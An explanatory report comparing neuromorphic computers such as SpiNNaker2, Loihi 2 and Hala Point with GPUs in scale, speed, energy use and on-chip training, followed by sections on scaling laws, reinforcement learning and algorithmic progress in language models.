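SpiNNaker's cores are ARM processors of the kind found in small electronic devices. Researchers can change the neuron model by changing the program, but the processor has to fetch and execute instructions for every update, which explains most of SpiNNaker's high energy use per operation. SpiNNaker2 adds circuits for exponentials, logarithms and random numbers, and a grid of 64 eight-bit multipliers in each core. The grid is a very small version of the multiplier grids in Google's TPUs and gives the chip nearly all of its peak speed, but it does not process spikes.

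IBM's TrueNorth uses a circuit for one type of neuron instead of a program. Each core has a 256 × 256 grid of possible connections, so a neuron can have at most 256 inputs. The chip cannot change its weights by learning. Intel's second research chip, Loihi 2, accepts short programs for different neuron models, and its spikes can carry a number. Both chips hold far more neurons than SpiNNaker2 because each core reuses the same circuits for hundreds or thousands of neurons in turn.

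BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, is closest to Mead's idea. A capacitor holds each neuron's voltage, and the charge leaks away through a circuit, so the voltage follows the equation without any calculation or time steps. The capacitors are so small that the neurons run about a thousand times as fast as biological ones. But every neuron needs its own circuit, no two circuits behave identically, and the 6-bit weights are as coarse as those of Intel's ETANN.

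### Proposed, built and usable machines

SpiNNaker has had over a million cores running at Manchester since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. In 2019 the SpiNNaker2 designers proposed a machine with 10 million cores. The largest they have built is at TU Dresden, which announced in *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) that the machine was going into operation with 35,000 chips and over five million cores.

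| Machine | Chips | Cores | Neurons (capacity) | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | over 55,000 | over 1 million | 0.9 billion | up to about 56 kW | Running since 2018 |
| Hala Point, Sandia | 1,152 | 140,544 | 1.15 billion | up to 2.6 kW | Research prototype, announced April 2024 |
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 35,000 | over 5 million | 5.2 billion | up to about 78 kW | In operation since April 2025, large-scale software unfinished in mid-2026 |
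| Braunfels, Sandia | about 1,150 | 175,000 | 0.15–0.18 billion | up to about 2.6 kW | Operational since June 2025 |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang | 960 | 552,000 | over 2 billion | about 2 kW | Unveiled August 2025 |
| JUBIS, Jülich | 4,320 | 656,640 | 0.65 billion | up to about 10 kW | Installed October 2026 |
| 10-million-core SpiNNaker2 | about 66,000 | 10 million | 9.9 billion | up to about 146 kW | Proposed 2019, not built |

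The power figures for the SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2 machines are the maximum power per chip multiplied by the number of chips, so they exclude cooling and other equipment. The neuron capacities of the Manchester, Dresden and Jülich machines and the proposed machine are also calculated from the capacity of a single chip.

Neuron counts are no more reliable than core counts. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025), a review in Nature, lists 235 million neurons for the Manchester machine and describes the figures in its chart as the most neurons implemented so far. Dresden's 5.2 billion is 22 times that number. But Steve Furber, who led the original SpiNNaker project, told TU Dresden that the new machine had "more than five times" the neurons of the old one. His ratio fits the table, which compares the capacities of both machines.

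Most of these machines can hold far larger networks than anyone has reported running on them. Vogginger (2025) wrote in a conference abstract, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, that Dresden's machine "will allow" real-time simulations of up to 5 billion neurons. A year later, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for using the machine at large scale was still under development. The gesture-recognition network in their paper had 7,859 neurons and ran on part of one chip. The software could simulate only about one second of input before it ran out of space to store the spikes.

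Hala Point is a similar case. Intel built it from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico (Intel, 2024). In Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard said the team had been developing algorithms to use it efficiently, because no system of that size had existed before. The planned uses were mainly physics and engineering calculations.

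Sandia also has a SpiNNaker2 machine, named Braunfels (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, 2025). It has 175,000 cores (The Next Platform, *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*) and simulates 150 to 180 million neurons, according to its manufacturer, SpiNNcloud (2025). That is about 1,000 neurons per core, the same as in the chip paper.

China's Darwin Monkey has 15 servers with 64 Darwin3 chips each. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) reports that the machine has run a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek language model and simulated animal brains from worm to macaque. The university gives no speeds or accuracy for these programs, so it is hard to tell how much of the machine they used.

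The newest machine is JUBIS, which stands beside the GPU supercomputer JUPITER at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that JUBIS has 656,640 cores. TU Dresden researchers founded Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, in 2021. The company said in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) that it had made over 70,000 chips in three designs and installed 12 racks. Dresden's eight racks hold about 4,400 chips each, so 12 full racks would have around 8 million cores in total, probably still fewer than the 10 million proposed for one machine.

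### The forecast of 10 billion neurons

Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. The largest machine in the table, Dresden's, has about half that many, and the proposed 10-million-core machine would have fallen just short.

BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) reports plans for a system with 4,320 chips and 656,640 cores, the same as JUBIS. Its reported capacity of at least 10.5 billion neurons appears to meet the forecast, but at 150,000 neurons per chip, the system would simulate only about 0.65 billion.

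For the total to reach 10.5 billion, each core would have to simulate 16,000 neurons. Its local memory would then have about 8 bytes per neuron, including the weights. At 300 megahertz, a core has 300,000 clock cycles per millisecond, so it could spend fewer than 19 of them on each neuron if the simulation ran in real time. External memory, slower simulation or using the chip's multipliers for neuron updates could each raise the capacity, but SpiNNcloud's own figure for Braunfels is 16 times lower per core. The forecast had therefore not come true by the end of 2026, unless one accepts the claim for Leipzig.

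### What the cores are worth in H100s

Five million cores sounds like far more than the 528 tensor cores of an H100, but a SpiNNaker2 core does about 30 billion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 tensor core does about 3.7 trillion. The whole Dresden machine can be converted into H100s with the speed of a single chip:

35,000 chips × 4.5 × 10^12 operations per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^17

1.6 × 10^17 ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 per H100 ≈ 80 H100s

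The 4.5 trillion operations per second is the highest speed Scholze and colleagues measured. The theoretical peak is 5.8 trillion (152 cores × 64 multipliers × 2 operations × 300 megahertz), which would raise the answer to about 100 H100s.

| Machine | Operations per second | H100s at peak |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, at one multiply-add per core per clock cycle | 0.4 × 10^15 | 0.2 |
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 158 × 10^15 | 80 |
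| JUBIS | 19 × 10^15 | 10 |
| Hala Point, as advertised | 20 × 10^15 | 10 |
| Hala Point, connections processed | 0.76 × 10^15 | 0.4 |

Hala Point appears twice because Intel gives two very different speeds. The advertised speed is 20 petaops (20 × 10^15 operations per second), slightly more than the FP8 speed of one Rubin GPU. But the machine can process only about 380 trillion 8-bit connections per second, which is 0.76 petaops if each takes a multiplication and an addition. The advertised speed probably includes operations that the chips skip. Intel measured Hala Point's efficiency with a network in which 90% of the connections were missing and only 10% of the neurons were active, so the chips had to do only about 1% of the operations. The input was random noise, so the test measured the machine's speed but not whether such a sparse network could do anything useful.

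Advertised speeds for SpiNNaker2 also vary. According to heise online, the commercial system with 656,640 cores performs up to 0.3 quintillion operations per second, about 15 times the total you get by multiplying the measured speed per chip by the number of chips.

The Dresden machine does not save power in dense 8-bit arithmetic. At full speed its chips would use about 78 kilowatts, while 80 H100s use 56. In its slower, more efficient mode, SpiNNaker2 does 2.8 trillion operations per joule, almost the same as an H100 running at its peak speed and 700 watts. A real program on an H100 would be less efficient than that, but SpiNNaker2's result also required all the data to fit in on-chip memory. Matching the H100 is still respectable for a chip made with a much older manufacturing process.

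The conversion to 80 H100s overstates the Dresden machine's speed on large layers. In the comparison with the A100, SpiNNaker2 did only about 0.1 trillion operations per second on the largest matrix multiplication, about 2% of the 4.5 trillion assumed in the conversion. Running at half the top clock rate explains only a factor of two. Spiking networks also don't use the multipliers in the same way. A chip can process about 1.8 billion spikes on connections per second, so the whole machine could process 63 trillion. An H100 can do up to 990 trillion multiply-adds per second, but it would normally also process the connections without spikes. The Dresden machine would therefore be faster than a single H100 at its peak only if fewer than about 6% of connections carried a spike in each step.

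The computing centre at Jülich has both a neuromorphic machine, JUBIS, and a GPU machine, JUPITER. JUBIS has the peak performance of about 10 H100s. JUPITER has about 6,000 nodes with four Grace Hopper chips each (von St. Vieth, 2025, *JUPITER*), and each of those roughly 24,000 chips contains an H100. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 3,000 times the peak of the Dresden machine.

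## Whether neuromorphic hardware can train networks

A neuromorphic chip adds training compute only if it can change a network's weights itself, which engineers call on-chip learning. Researchers have done this with small networks, but they still train most spiking networks on GPUs because backpropagation, the usual method, depends on operations that spiking neurons and neuromorphic cores do not easily support.

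### Why backpropagation fits these chips badly

For a spiking neuron, the gradient that backpropagation needs is almost always zero. Suppose a neuron fires at a voltage of 1 and has reached 0.82. Raising one of its weights might lift the voltage to 0.83, but the neuron still wouldn't fire, so the error would stay the same. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is infinite. Neither value shows which way to move the weight.

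Errors also have to travel backwards through the network. A neuromorphic core stores its weights so that it can quickly find the neurons an incoming spike affects, but the backward pass uses the same weights in the other direction, from receivers to senders. The backward pass also needs signed numbers, while a basic spike carries no number. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues point out in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2026) that each layer also has to wait for the errors from later layers before it can update its weights.

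The last difficulty is memory. A spiking neuron's voltage depends on earlier spikes, so the backward pass has to go back through every time step as well as every layer. This is backpropagation through time, and it requires a record of what each neuron did at each step. Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022), in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, worked out the cost for a speech network with 80 inputs, 120 spiking neurons that also connect to one another, and 12 outputs. One second of sound takes 100 steps:

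extra memory = 100 × (12 + 80 + 3 × 120) = 45,200 numbers

At 4 bytes per number, that is 181 kilobytes, more than the memory of a SpiNNaker2 core. A minute of sound would need 60 times as much memory.

### Learning rules for spiking networks

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) avoids all these problems by not calculating a gradient. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the connection gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the connection gets weaker. The size of the change shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows:

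size of change = A × e^(−gap ÷ τ)

With A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 5 milliseconds changes the weight by 0.0078. A core can calculate this change from information it already has. But the rule includes no measure of error, so it strengthens connections whether or not they help with the task. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* cites a spiking network that learned the MNIST digits with a similar rule and had an error rate of 8%. Cireşan's group reached 0.35% in 2010 with ordinary backpropagation.

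Surrogate gradients keep backpropagation but replace the unusable slope with a smooth one that is highest at the threshold and falls off on both sides. The program uses this slope only in the backward pass, so the neuron still either fires or doesn't in the forward pass. A simple choice is 1 minus the distance from the threshold, which gives 0.82 for the neuron above. If more activity from that neuron would reduce the error, its weights now rise even though it didn't fire. Edelmann (2026), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems*, tried STDP and two gradient-based methods on a radio receiver and judged backpropagation through time with surrogate gradients promising because it can draw on established machine learning methods. This method still sends errors backwards and stores every time step, so it suits a GPU better than a neuromorphic chip.

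E-prop, from Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, removes the journey back through time. While the network runs, it collects what it will need for the update:

1. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace. This is a fading record of the sender's recent spikes, multiplied by the receiver's surrogate slope, so it is large if the connection recently had a chance to influence the receiver.
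2. Each neuron gets a learning signal, which is the sum of the output errors weighted by the neuron's connections to the outputs.
3. The product of the two is the connection's share of the gradient for that step. The core adds up these products and then updates the weight.

If a trace is 0.5 and the learning signal is −0.2, the step contributes −0.1 to the gradient, which pushes the weight up. Memory use no longer depends on the length of the recording. E-prop loses some accuracy because it ignores how a spike changes what other neurons do later, but Bellec and colleagues found that it approaches the performance of backpropagation through time.

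Rostami and colleagues needed 360 neurons with e-prop to match a published network of 256 neurons that used backpropagation through time. E-prop stores traces for every connection, so their network needed 4.3 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.7 for the published one. E-prop would save memory only on inputs longer than about 600 steps.

EventProp calculates a true gradient by looking at when a neuron fires. Whether a neuron fires changes abruptly, but the moment at which it fires shifts smoothly as the weights change:

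shift in spike time ≈ −change in voltage ÷ rate at which the voltage is rising

If the voltage is rising by 0.1 per millisecond at the threshold and a larger weight adds 0.01 to the voltage, the spike comes 0.1 milliseconds earlier. After the forward pass, the program runs the network in reverse time. Neurons exchange errors only at the times they fired, so the backward traffic is as sparse as the forward traffic. But a neuron that never fired has no spike to shift, so it gets no error to learn from.

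The errors in EventProp are signed numbers, which SpiNNaker2 can send because its packets can carry data. Scholze and colleagues consider this hard or even impossible on neuromorphic chips with dedicated digital neuron circuits.

### Networks trained on the chips

Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues trained a network on the SpiNNaker2 chip with EventProp (*Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2*, 2024). Scholze and colleagues later measured Rostami's e-prop program on the finished chip, and Hajizada and colleagues ran a continual learning system on Intel's Loihi 2.

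| | EventProp | E-prop | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | SpiNNaker2 | SpiNNaker2 | Loihi 2 |
| Task | Points in a yin-yang symbol | 12 classes of spoken words | 40 classes of objects on video |
| Weights on the chip | 960 | 25,000 | Up to 384,000 |
| Compared with | RTX 4070 GPU | V100 GPU | CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano |
| What was timed | One batch of 22 examples | Whole training run | One example |
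| Time, chip against comparison | 61 against 6.6 milliseconds | 500 against 2 hours | 0.33 against 0.54 milliseconds |
| Energy, chip against comparison | 27 against 89 millijoules | 525 against 646 kilojoules | 0.05 against 3.5 millijoules |

In the EventProp experiment, a network with 120 hidden neurons classified points by which of three parts of a yin-yang symbol they belonged to. It received each point's coordinates as spike times. A network without hidden neurons gets only about 64% right, so the task is a reasonable test of whether errors reach the earlier layer. After 40 passes through 5,000 points, the network's accuracy closely matched that of a simulation on ordinary hardware. At 61 milliseconds per batch, the training would take about nine minutes on the chip and one minute on the GPU.

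SpiNNaker2 used 31% of the GPU's energy per training step. The GPU figure leaves out the rest of the computer, which favours the GPU, and Béna and colleagues warn that other programs may have affected the measurement. A larger problem is that the GPU, an RTX 4070, drew only 13.5 of the roughly 200 watts it can use, because a network with 960 weights uses very little of its capacity. If the GPU could have processed 72 examples instead of 22 in the same time and at the same power, the two chips would have used equal energy per example.

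The speech network trained with e-prop is more demanding. Trained on a prototype of SpiNNaker2, it recognised 91.12% of the test recordings, compared with an average of 91.2% when Rostami's group trained it on a GPU. Training on the finished chip took 500 hours because it worked in real time, spending one second on each one-second recording. The formula for ordinary networks gives about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP for the run, or 15 million per second, which is only slightly faster than the 1998 server that trained LeNet-5. The speed was low partly because the chip ran in real time. On the prototype, the cores needed about 200,000 of the 650,000 clock cycles in each step, so they could have run perhaps three times as fast.

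The program also couldn't use SpiNNaker2's multiplier grids, because they handle only integers and e-prop needed 32-bit floating point. The Dresden machine matches 80 H100s only when it uses those grids, so the comparison does not apply to this kind of training.

Scholze and colleagues report that e-prop used 52 kilojoules on SpiNNaker2 and 419 on the V100, about 8 times as much. The program occupied only 12 of SpiNNaker2's 152 cores, so they counted only 7.9% of the chip's standby power. They made a similar adjustment for the V100, which was 27% busy. If all the power each chip drew is counted, SpiNNaker2 used 525 kilojoules and the V100 646, a saving of only 19%. To achieve the larger saving, the other 140 cores would have to do useful work at the same time, such as by training on 12 recordings at once, which the program did not do.

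The Loihi 2 system learns to recognise objects from video, one image at a time. A conventional network, trained beforehand and run on a GPU, first turns each image into 1,280 numbers. Loihi 2 compares these with stored examples, called prototypes, and the label of the most similar one is its answer. In the full learning rule, a correct answer moves the winning prototype towards the new image and a wrong one moves it away:

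weight change = α × (r × input − weight × similarity)

Here α is the learning rate, r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the last term keeps the prototype from growing without limit. This rule has run only in simulation. On the chip, software limitations meant that a prototype could not be changed once it was written. If the answer is wrong or nothing similar is stored, the chip saves the new image as another prototype. This method is close to the one Intel's Ni1000 used in the 1990s, and it needs about twice as many prototypes as the full rule.

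After 25 videos of each type of object, the Loihi 2 chip classified 90.0% of test images correctly. A standard method that keeps retraining on stored images reached 90.8%, and the best conventional method reached 96.2%. Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots, used 70 times as much energy as Loihi 2 when running nearly the same algorithm on its CPU, and 183 times as much when running it on its GPU.

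Those figures leave out the conversion of images into numbers. With an efficient 8-bit version of that network, the learning step accounts for 15% of the energy that the Jetson's GPU uses above its idle level, so a learning chip that used no energy would save at most 15%. Learning's share would be larger if the chip also had to adapt the layers that process the image, but nobody has shown such adaptation on Loihi 2.

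### Was the GPU fairly loaded?

Rostami's group trained on the V100 in batches of 100, while SpiNNaker2 updated its weights after every recording. They estimated that the V100 would need 17 days with a batch size of one, not much less than the 21 days (500 hours) on SpiNNaker2. Even at its standby power of 44 watts, the V100 would use about 65 megajoules in those 17 days, more than 120 times as much as the whole SpiNNaker2 chip.

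A batch of one is the right comparison for a device that has to learn from each example as it arrives, and in that comparison the neuromorphic chip clearly uses less energy. Hajizada and colleagues traced the Jetson GPU's poor result to the fixed overhead of starting each small calculation. Loihi 2 did more than six times as many multiplications as the GPU and still finished sooner. But a developer who already has all the training data has no reason to train on one example at a time.

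Scholze and colleagues also used a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU to run the six layers from their A100 comparison. In the full results, the comparison between the chips changes with the size of the task.

| Layer | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 inputs, 64 outputs | 0.11 ms, 0.06 mJ | 0.012 ms, 1.3 mJ | 0.33 ms, 1.0 mJ |
| 3,072 inputs, 768 outputs | 0.94 ms, 0.8 mJ | 0.024 ms, 2.6 mJ | 0.40 ms, 1.5 mJ |
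| Convolution on a 240 × 320 image | 3.0 ms, 2.2 mJ | 0.053 ms, 7.0 mJ | 0.66 ms, 3.8 mJ |
| Convolution inside a network | 3.9 ms, 2.3 mJ | 0.039 ms, 4.6 mJ | 0.60 ms, 2.6 mJ |
| First layer, 512 examples | 4.0 ms, 2.4 mJ | 0.015 ms, 1.6 mJ | 0.35 ms, 1.2 mJ |
| Second layer, 512 examples | 24.5 ms, 17 mJ | 0.034 ms, 4.2 mJ | 0.97 ms, 8.0 mJ |

The A100 is a poor comparison for the small layers. It needed batches of at least 17 examples, and on the smallest layer it ran at only about 0.01% of its peak speed. The Jetson is a better match for a low-power chip and had no such minimum. SpiNNaker2's energy advantage over the Jetson is 16-fold on the smallest layer but 2-fold or less on the next three.

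The two matrix products with 512 examples most resemble conventional training, and on these even the Jetson used less energy than SpiNNaker2. Even on the larger one, the A100 reached only about 11% of its peak, so a bigger layer would probably have widened its lead.

### Where spiking networks learn in practice

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes the common alternative to on-chip learning, which is to train a spiking network on standard digital hardware with surrogate gradients and then copy the weights to the neuromorphic chip. Scholze and colleagues did this with the gesture-recognition network they used to test SpiNNaker2's power saving. The network scored 94.0% in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and 92.04% on the chip, which could process only the first second of each gesture.

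Large spiking models are also trained on GPUs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain, a family of brain-inspired language models from 2025, on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Researchers who ran a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2 that year also started from a model trained on GPUs. Such projects may reduce the cost of using a model, but they add to the demand for GPU training.

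Some groups run the forward pass on the neuromorphic chip and calculate the gradients on an ordinary computer, much as users of Intel's ETANN did around 1990. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* describes another arrangement, in which researchers optimise a network's starting weights and then transfer them to neuromorphic hardware, where a single e-prop update adapts the network to a new task. Even Béna's on-chip experiment relied on a PyTorch simulation to find good settings, including the learning rate.

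Headlines about speed rarely distinguish between training a network and using one. In July 2026, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that it was 50 to 478 times as fast as systems using the A100 at reconstructing the folded surface of a brain, which took it less than half a second. This could be valuable during surgery, but it is one specialised calculation, and the reported figures do not include training. The A100 is also three generations older than Rubin.

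### The case for sparse algorithms

Scholze and colleagues argue that dense layers are the wrong test for neuromorphic hardware. They expect neuromorphic chips to gain more from algorithms in which most units are inactive most of the time, because skipping individual operations on a GPU often saves neither time nor energy.

Simulating a fruit fly's brain is a good example of such a workload. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 chips. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than software on conventional hardware, and the speedup was greater when fewer neurons fired.

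However, the simulated brain did not learn. To make it fit, Wang and colleagues let connections with equal weights share an entry in memory, which reduced the largest number of inputs to a neuron from 10,356 to 165. Learning would have made those weights differ, so the connections could not have shared entries.

Sparse learning does not automatically save time. In the Loihi 2 experiment, updating only the winning prototype took as long as updating all of them, because the chip read every adjustable weight before discarding the unwanted changes. Running the learning phase once per image instead of at every time step made the whole process 5.6 times as fast. GPUs can also exploit sparsity if it comes in large blocks, as in Beam, which uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token. Neuromorphic training therefore needs a task on which much finer sparsity reduces the work without reducing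 accuracy.

A convincing demonstration would train a network from scratch on a neuromorphic machine, match the accuracy of the best GPU-trained network for the task, and use less energy or money in total. The GPU's programmers would have to be free to choose the network and batch size they run, and the task would have to be large enough to keep the GPU busy. The totals for both machines would have to cover the whole system, including data preparation.

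The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden appears to have enough memory for such a test. Rostami's e-prop program used about 27 bytes per weight. At that rate, a network with 100 million weights would need 2.7 gigabytes, the data memory of about 180 of the machine's 35,000 chips. But the e-prop network had only 25,000 weights, while AlexNet had 2,400 times as many in 2012, and the program's accuracy and speed with 100 million weights are unknown.

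## What more compute has done for learning

GPUs and similar accelerators have supplied almost all the growth in training compute, and neuromorphic machines have added very little. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in neural networks came from that growth, because methods and datasets changed over the same period. The digit reader that Bell Laboratories trained in 1989 is small enough that one person can change the speed, the methods and the data separately.

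### The 1989 network on a laptop

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network as closely as the original description allowed and trained it on a laptop's CPU. Training took about 90 seconds instead of three days, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. An A100 GPU was slower than the laptop because the network is tiny and processes one image at a time.

The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from the later MNIST collection to the same size and picked 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He then added newer methods one after another and also tried a larger training set.

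| Version | Training images | Passes | Test images misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 23 | 102 |
| Rebuilt network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| With a new error measure | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| With a new update rule as well | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
| With slightly shifted images as well | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
| With dropout and AlexNet's simpler units as well | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| Rebuilt network, more images | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
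| All the new methods, more images | 50,000 | – | 24 |

Speed alone did not improve accuracy, because the laptop did much the same arithmetic as the workstation. The difference between 102 and 82 errors is weak evidence of a real improvement, since the test images differ. Using the time saved for more passes through the same images did not help much either. With the new error measure, the network misread none of its 7,291 training images but still misread 87 test images, so it had little left to learn from the training set.

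Compute mattered because the changes that helped needed more of it. Training with the new methods took almost four times as long and would have needed nearly 12 days on the Sun. The run with 50,000 images and 100 passes processed 30 times as many images as the original, which would have taken the Sun about three months. A group in 1989 could have waited that long for one result, but it could hardly have tried several versions.

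Karpathy expected further gains to require a larger network. Cireşan's group trained a much larger one in 2010, and it made far fewer errors, though distorted training images also helped. The claim that old networks lacked only fast machines is therefore wrong for the zip code network if the network, method and data stay as they were in 1989. It is closer to the truth if designers can also enlarge the network and the training set.

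### How error falls with compute

The effect of more compute can be measured more exactly in language models because developers have trained so many of them at different sizes. The usual measure of error is the loss. At each position in a text it has not processed before, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and 50% gives 0.69.

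In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the group trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, write it as:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited amount of text. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, which relates the formula to compute.

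Suppose that E is 1.9, the model and data terms are both 0.3, and both exponents are 0.31, so the loss is 2.5. A developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and the dataset 3.16 times as large, since 3.16 × 3.16 = 10. The model and data terms each shrink to 3.16^−0.31, or 70%, of their former size.

| Change | Model term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
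| 10 times the compute, split equally | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2.32 |
| 100 times the compute, split equally | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.20 |
| 100 times the compute, all for a larger model | 0.07 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| Infinitely large model, same text | 0 | 0.30 | 2.20 |

Ten times the compute removes 30% of the avoidable error but lowers the total loss by only 7%. The last row shows that with a fixed dataset, even an infinitely large model would do no better than one that grew tenfold along with its training text.

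How much loss falls with more compute depends on the experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report that avoidable loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.154 in Hoffmann's experiments and −0.093 in their own, so ten times the compute reduces it by 30% and 19% respectively. The two groups used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

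In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of Hoffmann's charts and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them poorly. Their fit has exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data, which would make the drop 34%. Because these exponents are nearly equal, the corrected formula supports Hoffmann's main advice to increase model size and data at the same rate.

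That advice replaced Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 recommendation to put most extra compute into a larger model. Later researchers traced the earlier result partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models. Ho and colleagues calculate that a leading model trained on Hoffmann's advice needs between a quarter and a half of the compute it would need under Kaplan's. The saving required no new hardware or new type of network, but Hoffmann's group had to train many models to find it.

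### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), under the name log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

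Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. It was measured on text from OpenAI's own code, so the figures can't be compared with the losses in the table above.

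Research itself may have sped up less than sevenfold. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the long first stage of training, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research and a large stock of unused compute at once. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which fits this account, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the sudden improvement came from the research and how much from the compute.

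Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what models now learn. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

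o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index of model capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first such models appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute.

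Developers still needed compute despite these gains. Reflection AI spent more than twice as many GPU-days on reinforcement learning as on the first stage of training Beam. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, has said that companies now spend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but he cited only "what people say on Twitter" (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

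Longer answers cost compute every time someone uses the model. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 100 billion parameters:

short answer of 100 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP

long answer of 10,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

If training such a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generating 15 billion long answers would take the same amount of compute. A developer can get better answers from the same trained network by using more compute on each one, but this leaves fewer chips for training the next network.

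Nobody has fully separated the two effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that reinforcement learning, compute per answer and written-out reasoning all increased within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of its four measures of capability. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. The gains from reinforcement learning may therefore be narrower than those from pretraining.

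### How much compute better methods save

Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the saving from 231 language models of 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They assumed that each year's improvements worked as if the model and its dataset had been larger:

effective size = actual size × e^(rate of progress × years)

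They put this into the Chinchilla formula, with a separate rate for data, and looked for the rates that best matched the published results. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over the nine years from 2014, this adds up to a saving of about 22,000 times. The compute that developers actually used rose about a millionfold in the same period, so on a log scale its share of the combined growth is:

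ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1,000,000 × 22,000) = 13.8 ÷ 23.8 = 58%

A different calculation, which asks how much each factor lowered the models' predicted error, attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale.

The 22,000 figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which over nine years means a saving of between about 200 times and 3 million times. No pair of models in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, so the statistics cannot fully separate their effects.

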